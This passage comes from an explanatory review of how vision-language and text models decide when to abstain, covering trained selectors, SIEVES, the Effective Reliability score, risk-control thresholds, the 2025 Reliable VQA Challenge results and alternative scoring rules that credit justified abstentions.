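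Geifman and El-Yaniv had assumed that the best results would require training the answering model and the selection function together. When Dancette and colleagues tried this with OFA-Base by summing the two training objectives, coverage at 1% risk was 16.04%, against 26.64% when they trained the Selector after the answering model. They suspect the Selector did worse because its inputs and targets kept changing as the answering model learned. Their method of joint training was simple, and a better one might raise coverage.

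### When the questions change

All the results so far come from test questions much like the training questions. Real users will ask other things, so Dancette and colleagues mixed in questions from AdVQA, a dataset for which people deliberately wrote questions that VQA models get wrong. The photographs come from the same source as those in VQA v2, and only the questions differ. For OFA-Large, coverage at 1% risk fell as follows.

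| Share of adversarial questions | MaxProb | Selector, separate data | Selector, peers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.31% | 30.86% | 32.92% |
| 10% | 1.30% | 23.53% | 25.38% |
| 33% | 0.13% | 9.18% | 9.44% |
| 50% | 0.12% | 5.56% | 3.51% |
| 67% | 0.08% | 3.03% | 0.08% |

With 10% adversarial questions, OFA-Large's accuracy fell by only three points, but MaxProb lost more than nine tenths of its coverage. None of the models Dancette and colleagues tested reached 5% coverage with MaxProb on this mixture. The trained Selectors did far better, but they also failed when the share of adversarial questions was higher. Once half the questions were adversarial, the ordinary Selector did better than the one trained on peers' scores. A Selector trained on both peers' scores and some of the model's own mistakes on unseen questions recovered part of the loss.

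These figures are also optimistic because they use the best threshold for each mixture, which a developer could not know in advance. Dancette and colleagues set CLIP-ViL's threshold for 1% risk on ordinary questions and then added 10% adversarial ones. The actual risk was 1.59% with MaxProb and 1.14% with the peer-trained Selector. Thresholds carried over much less well when the adversarial share was larger.

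Kamath and colleagues had improved abstention on unfamiliar text questions by training their classifier partly on questions from another dataset. Doing the same here with questions from VizWiz and a dataset that requires outside knowledge slightly lowered OFA-Base's coverage on the 10% mixture, from 19.00% to 18.48%.

Questions from blind users were easier to handle than adversarial ones. On an even mixture of VQA v2 and VizWiz questions, OFA-Base answered 11.81% at 1% risk with a peer-trained Selector and none with MaxProb. Dancette and colleagues attribute the high coverage to VizWiz looking so different from VQA v2 that its questions are easy to tell apart. This may not help blind users much, since a system could reach that coverage by answering mostly VQA v2 questions and declining the VizWiz ones.

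### Judging models from the outside

The Selector needs the answering model's internal representations as input, a practical limitation that better training cannot remove. The size and meaning of these representations differ between models, so each model needs its own Selector. Companies that sell access to their strongest models generally return only the output, so their customers cannot use a Selector with those models.

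Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, therefore use only what an outside user can see. (This is again Marcus Rohrbach.) They require the answering model to zoom in on the image and return the cropped regions along with its reasoning and answer. A smaller model, adapted from Google's open Gemma-3-4B, reads all of this and produces three scores: whether the answer is correct, whether the crops contain the relevant part of the image, and whether the crops support the answer. The confidence is a weighted sum:

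*g′* = 0.6 × correctness + 0.3 × location + 0.1 × support

Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for correctness, but only 0.2 for location and 0.1 for support because the crop seems to show the wrong object. Its confidence is 0.61. A second answer scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.9 for both location and support, so its confidence is 0.84 and it ranks higher.

The training labels for location are based on objects marked in the images. The crops must contain, on average, at least 75% of the relevant object's area. For the support labels, Rodriguez and Rohrbach had another vision-language model compare the crops with the answer, and its labels matched human labels in 92% of 200 sampled cases. All the training answers came from Pixel-Reasoner, a small open model. They then applied the selector to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro without further training.

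On HR-Bench-8k, a set of 800 questions about very detailed images, Gemini 3 Pro with crops answered 90.1% correctly. At 1% risk, it could answer 4.5% of the questions with a selector trained only to predict correctness, and 14.4% with SIEVES. Both selectors saw the crops, so the improvement comes from training SIEVES to judge the evidence. But those are 36 and 115 questions in a single run, and the 1% limit allows only one error among the 115. At 5% risk, SIEVES did worse, allowing the model to answer 50.9% of the questions, compared with 56.5% for the other selector.

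Rodriguez and Rohrbach's wider comparison of the two selectors is more convincing. With three answering models and five benchmarks, SIEVES had higher average coverage across risk limits in 14 of the 15 combinations. Coverage was still often very low. On VizWiz, Gemini 3 Pro with SIEVES answered 8.1% of questions at 20% risk and none at 1%, 5% or 10%.

A trained selector does not always beat an untrained score. On V\* Bench, which tests small details in large images, Rodriguez and Rohrbach also asked an existing vision-language model whether Gemini 3 Pro's answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. At 5% risk, this untrained score covered 93.5% of questions, while the trained correctness-only selector covered 40.7% and SIEVES covered 95.0%.

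These figures exaggerate the gap. V\* Bench has only 191 questions, and the figures pool five answers to each. Gemini's overall error was 5.7%, so close to the limit that a few badly ranked mistakes could greatly change the coverage. When computed separately for each of the five runs, coverage averaged 91.3% for the untrained score, 84.4% for SIEVES and 77.0% for the correctness-only selector, and it varied widely between runs for the two trained selectors. The untrained score still came first, but it did poorly elsewhere. On AdVQA at 10% risk, it covered nothing, while the correctness-only selector covered 32.5%.

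### Is this self-awareness?

Whitehead and colleagues write that their work lays the groundwork for models with "the self-awareness to abstain if and only if they don't know the answer". Their system is still some way from that goal. The answering model is unchanged and gives the same wrong answers with the same misplaced confidence. A second network, trained on labelled examples of the first model's correct and incorrect answers, decides which answers to withhold.

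The term has some merit because the Selector gets its information from inside the answering model. With the combined representation as its only input, the Selector reached about four times MaxProb's coverage at 1% risk. The model's internal state therefore contains signs of likely error that its final probabilities do not reflect well. But using those signs required another network and tens of thousands of human-labelled questions.

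The later methods fit the term even less. Learning from Your Peers trains the Selector on other models' mistakes, and on ordinary questions this Selector does better than one trained on the answering model's own mistakes. SIEVES was trained on Pixel-Reasoner's answers but could also rank Gemini's without access to Gemini's internals. Much of what these selectors learn seems to be which questions are hard and what a well-supported answer looks like, and an outside observer can learn that too.

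Training the answering model itself to abstain would come closer to self-awareness. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares this approach with using a separate rule to decide when text-only language models should abstain. Models trained to abstain appeared to do better, but largely because the training had improved their answers rather than their decisions about when to abstain. Separate selectors also have limits with text. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a trained selector raised coverage and lowered risk on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but showed no clear benefit on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. In the same experiments, training the answering model to abstain by reinforcement learning gave inconclusive results.

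## Scoring right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together

When two systems are compared on coverage and risk, often neither is better on both. If one answers 40% of questions at 1% risk and another answers 60% at 3%, the better choice depends on how much harm an error does. Comparing coverage at the same risk avoids this problem, but it requires using the test answers to choose thresholds. When developers fix their thresholds beforehand, each system ends up at a slightly different risk, and Whitehead and colleagues point out that the coverages are then no longer directly comparable. They therefore propose a single score, Effective Reliability (Φc), in which the user sets a penalty *c* for a wrong answer.

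### How the score works

The score for one question depends on whether the system answers and on the VQA accuracy (Acc) of its answer:

Φc(*x*) = Acc(*x*) if the system answers and Acc(*x*) > 0
Φc(*x*) = −*c* if the system answers and Acc(*x*) = 0
Φc(*x*) = 0 if the system abstains

The total score is the average over all questions, including those the system declines. It is modeled on the "effectiveness function" of De Stefano, Sansone and Vento (2000), who added a reject option to classifiers that otherwise answer everything in *To reject or not to reject*. Their function has separate penalties for errors and rejections. They suggested a negative score for rejecting, but Whitehead and colleagues set it to zero.

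Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets seven fully right and three entirely wrong. Its score is (7 − 3*c*)/10, which is 0.4 at *c* = 1, −2.3 at *c* = 10 and −29.3 at *c* = 100. If it answers only five and gets them all right, it scores 0.5 at every *c*. A negative score is worse than abstaining on every question, which scores 0.

The cost also determines how sure a system should be before it answers. If an answer can only be fully right, with probability *p*, or entirely wrong, then answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive when

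*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

The break-even confidence is therefore 50% at *c* = 1, 90.9% at *c* = 10 and 99.0% at *c* = 100.

Partial credit complicates the rule. Suppose one answer is certain to score 0.9, and another has a 90% chance of scoring 1 and a 10% chance of scoring 0. The Selector should rank them equally, because it is meant to predict accuracy and both have an expected accuracy of 0.9. At *c* = 100, however, the first has an expected Φ of 0.9 and the second 0.9 − 10 = −9.1. A selection function designed for Φ would also need to estimate the chance that an answer is entirely wrong.

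Whitehead and colleagues chose zero for abstentions because it gives the score a clear ceiling. If a system abstains exactly when its answer is entirely wrong, its score equals the model's accuracy at every *c*. The proof takes two lines:

If Acc(*x*) > 0, the system answers, so Φc(*x*) = Acc(*x*).
If Acc(*x*) = 0, the system abstains, so Φc(*x*) = 0 = Acc(*x*).

No selection function can do better with the same answers, since Φc(*x*) is never greater than Acc(*x*).

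### What the 2022 models scored

The table gives CLIP-ViL's results, with scores multiplied by 100 as in the paper. Whitehead and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise Φ on the validation questions and then applied it to the test questions.

| Selection function | Φ1 | Φ10 | Φ100 | Risk at *c* = 100 | Coverage at *c* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always answers) | 47.68 | −153.27 | −2162.82 | 29.99% | 100% |
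| MaxProb | 54.77 | 21.93 | 2.82 | 0.98% | 7.27% |
| Vector scaling | 55.00 | 23.16 | 5.29 | 0.78% | 9.96% |
| Selector | 55.47 | 25.93 | 8.00 | 0.60% | 11.37% |
| Perfect abstention | 70.01 | 70.01 | 70.01 | 9.86% | 77.67% |

CLIP-ViL scores −2162.82 at *c* = 100 when it answers every question. About 22.3% of its answers match no annotator and lose it about 2,233 points, while the rest gain it 70. With MaxProb, it scores slightly higher than a system that never answers. The Selector has the highest score for all four models at all three values of *c*, and its lead over MaxProb for CLIP-ViL grows from 0.70 points at *c* = 1 to 5.18 at *c* = 100.

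When the penalty *c* for a wrong answer is high, the score depends on very few answers. The Selector's figures imply that only about 35 of its roughly 12,100 answers were entirely wrong, but they reduced its score from 11.3 to 8.0. Each additional wrong answer would lower the score by another 0.09 points, so small differences at *c* = 100 mean little. With the Selector, ViLBERT scored 5.38 and the more accurate VisualBERT scored 4.82. That gap is equivalent to about six wrong answers, and each score comes from a single run.

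### Partly right answers and wrong labels

Φ never penalises an answer that is at least partly right. An answer that only one of the ten annotators gave earns 0.3 at any *c*, while an answer that none of them gave loses *c*. At *c* = 100, matching a single annotator scores 100.3 points more than matching none, even though that annotator may have made a mistake. Risk is much harsher on the same answer, counting it as 0.7 of an error.

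The two measures therefore set different targets for a perfect system. To maximize Φ, it would answer 77.67% of the questions, with a risk of 9.86%, but to stay within a 1% risk limit, it could answer only 65.71%. This difference has mattered little in practice so far. At *c* = 100, the selective models' risks were between 0.60% and 1.36%, because the models could not avoid entirely wrong answers without also withholding many partly right ones. The difference could matter more as confidence scores get better at identifying entirely wrong answers.

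Errors in the reference answers are a more immediate concern, since at *c* = 100 one wrongly marked answer cancels a hundred right ones. Whitehead and colleagues checked this by hand. For every combination of model and selection function, they looked at each answer that had incurred the penalty, and found four ways in which a penalty could be unfair:

- the annotators had missed a valid answer
- the model had expressed the right answer in different words
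- the model had given only part of the right answer
- the model and the annotators differed only in singular and plural

On average, about 93% of the penalised answers really were wrong. For the Selector, the figure was only 85% to 88% depending on the model, so roughly one in eight of its penalties was unfair. For CLIP-ViL, that was 6 answers out of 47. Treating those six as abstentions raised the Selector's score from 8.74 to 9.31, and the same correction raised MaxProb's from 1.32 to 1.69. These scores come from a single run, so they differ from the ten-run averages above. The correction did not change the ranking of the selection functions for any model, and the Selector's lead over MaxProb grew slightly for all four.

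The check covered only one kind of label error, because Whitehead and colleagues did not examine the answers that had earned credit. If 12 of the Selector's 12,100 answers were wrong but matched a mistaken annotator, penalising them would lower its score by more than a point.

### Choosing the threshold in advance

Unlike the coverage figures, the Φ scores already reflect the performance lost by choosing a threshold without seeing the test answers. That loss can be large at *c* = 100, where one wrong answer among the 21,878 validation questions changes the score by almost half a point, so a few chance errors can move the best threshold a long way. Over ten runs, the Selector's coverage at *c* = 100 averaged 11.37% with a standard deviation of 2.11 points.

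Thresholds chosen for a target risk carried over to similar questions with only small errors in risk, but the errors in coverage can be larger. In Whitehead and colleagues' check, the Selector answered 2.79 percentage points more of the questions at the 1% risk target than it should have. The check also doesn't guarantee that the errors will be as small on another set of questions.

Two families of statistical methods, conformal prediction and risk control, can provide such an assurance. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Whitehead and colleagues note that such sets are awkward for VQA. "Yellow" and "brown" might both be true of some bananas, but a set containing both "yes" and "no" is useless to a user. Risk control suits abstention better, because the system still gives one answer or none, and the guarantee applies to its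 error rate.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give a recent example for text questions. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, their method uses labelled questions to find a threshold at which an upper limit on the true error rate stays within the user's target. The simpler of their two formulas for this limit is

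upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of labelled questions the system would answer at that threshold and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

Strict targets require a lot of data. With δ = 5% and a single candidate threshold, this formula needs about 15,000 answers with no errors to certify a risk of 1%. The second formula, an exact calculation for answers that are either right or wrong, needs 299. In Dong and Shinnou's tests on trivia questions with a 5% target, Qwen2.5-14B answered 62.1% of the questions under the exact formula, with an actual error of 4.0%. The simpler formula gave no acceptable threshold in any of 100 random splits. For the weaker Vicuna-7B, even the exact formula failed in 99 of the 100.

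The guarantee counts "unattainable" as a success, so it is less informative about the cases where the method returns a threshold. On a set of commonsense questions, the method returned a threshold for Vicuna-13B at the 5% target in 14 of 100 splits, and the error in those splits averaged 5.5%. The proof also assumes a list of candidate thresholds fixed in advance and a correction for the list's length, but the experiments used neither.

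Applying the method to VQA would raise further difficulties. The exact formula cannot handle partly right answers, although the simpler one can. Dong and Shinnou did not test targets below 5%. Most importantly, the guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the labelled ones, so it would not protect against adversarial questions like those the trained Selectors failed on.

### The 2025 Reliable VQA Challenge

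The Reliable VQA Challenge, part of a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision, used Φ100 as a competition measure. Each team submitted an answer and a confidence score for every question, and one threshold for the whole test set. In *Improving VQA Reliability*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the winning system, which they built at the Chinese video company Bilibili.

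| Entry | Accuracy | Φ100 | C@0.5% | C@1% | C@5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 84.11% | 39.64 | 45.67% | 54.12% | 78.55% |
| jokur | 84.05% | 32.06 | 40.67% | 49.30% | 75.30% |
| TIMM | 83.91% | 31.31 | 37.93% | 46.46% | 72.86% |
| Freedom | 82.99% | 22.73 | 29.21% | 44.71% | 76.65% |
| Baseline | 81.35% | 23.00 | 26.98% | 39.75% | 71.78% |

The top three were within 0.2 points of each other on accuracy, so nearly all of the winner's 7.58-point lead on Φ100 came from better decisions about when to abstain. The winning system generated answers with Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. Two selectors estimated the quality of each answer from the model's internal state and from representations of the question and the answer. Wu and colleagues also trained two versions of a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge whether the answer was correct, and used the probability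 of the word "correct" as a confidence score. The final confidence was a weighted average in which the scores from these two versions together counted for 75%.

One selector alone gave a Φ100 of 30.91, and adding the other raised it only to 31.52. Adding the first outside judge raised it to 36.31, and the second raised it to 39.64. These larger gains support the earlier evidence that a separate model can detect errors that a selector reading the answering model's own state will miss. The selectors estimated the probability of each level of VQA accuracy, including zero, which Φ requires. Wu and colleagues then reduced these estimates to an expected accuracy, so there may have been room for improvement.

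Team Freedom had higher coverage than the baseline at every risk limit, but a slightly lower Φ100. A poor threshold may be the reason. The coverage figures use the best threshold for each limit, while Φ100 uses the one the team submitted, and a slightly lenient threshold lets in wrong answers that each lose 100 points. Freedom may also have had fewer partly wrong answers and more entirely wrong ones among those it was most confident about. The gap is only 0.27 points, and three wrong answers would account for it on a test set the size of the 2022 one.

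The winner's 39.64 is not directly comparable with CLIP-ViL's 8.00 because the challenge used the official VQA v2 test set, whereas Whitehead and colleagues tested on half of the validation set. CLIP-ViL's published accuracy on the official set is 74.17%, about four points higher than on that half. It is safer to compare each system's score with the score it would have received with perfect abstention. The winner reached 47% of that score, and CLIP-ViL with the Selector reached 11%.

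### Should a justified abstention earn credit?

Some researchers object that a system earns no credit under Φ for correctly declining an unanswerable question. If a blind user's photograph does not show the label they ask about, "I can't tell" is the best reply, but it scores zero, the same as declining an easy question.

*Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative called decision utility. A right answer receives its accuracy score, a justified abstention receives 1, and wrong answers and unjustified abstentions receive 0. For VizWiz, an abstention is justified if the dataset labels the question unanswerable. For Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, an abstention is justified if the model does not rank the right dish first and also fails to name it in any of ten separate attempts.

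The main weakness of decision utility is that it does not penalise errors. On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, so guessing can only help. Systems can also score well by abstaining on every question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that InternVL3.5 would score 44.35% on Food-101 this way, compared with 29.08% and 29.41% for the two methods they propose.

They therefore report Φ1 as well, and the two measures sometimes lead to different conclusions. On VizWiz, their two methods gave LLaVA-Mistral nearly equal decision utilities of 40.29% and 40.00%, but Φ1 scores of −20.06 and −9.02. Never answering would have scored 32.42% on decision utility and 0 on Φ1, so both methods did better than never answering on decision utility but worse on Φ1. Across the five models with detailed VizWiz results, eight of the ten Φ1 scores for the new methods were negative.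 Zhang and colleagues stress that their methods improved Φ at error penalties of 1, 10 and 100 for all nine models they tested, but the improvement is over a standard decoding method that rarely abstains and is therefore easy to beat when the penalty is high.

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) also credits justified abstention, but uses the harmonic mean of how often a model answers solvable questions correctly and how often it declines unanswerable ones. A model that declines every question therefore scores zero. Like decision utility, this measure has no parameter for how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

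The disagreement is partly about which abstentions to measure. Credit based on labels makes sense for questions that nobody could answer, because every system should abstain on them. The penalty for an error matters more when a question has an answer but the model can't provide it. *I-CALM* (2026) also treats this case separately for text-only models.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2026) shows that penalising errors and rewarding abstentions can be equivalent. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −*c*. Adding *c* to every score and dividing by 1 + *c* turns these into 1, *c*/(1 + *c*) and 0, without changing which system comes first. Except for partly right answers, Φ100, where *c* = 100, is therefore equivalent to giving every abstention 0.99 of a point. The real difference between Φ and decision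 utility is that Φ treats all abstentions alike, while decision utility rewards only those that a label justifies.

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on the more common practice of scoring accuracy alone. Abstaining then earns nothing and any guess has some chance of being right, so guessing is always the better strategy. They examined ten influential language-model benchmarks and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes four other benchmarks for the same reason, and adds that such scores can teach a model to guess when developers use them as training rewards. Changing the reward seems to help. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

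The ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, depends on the scoring rule. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty per error, *c*, is above about 0.08. At *c* = 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini scores −56.2.

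Whitehead and colleagues adjust the threshold to the cost of errors without telling the answering model that cost. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating it in the question, so that a test also measures whether the model adapts. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how sure a system should be before it answers, so a developer will usually have to choose *c* for them.
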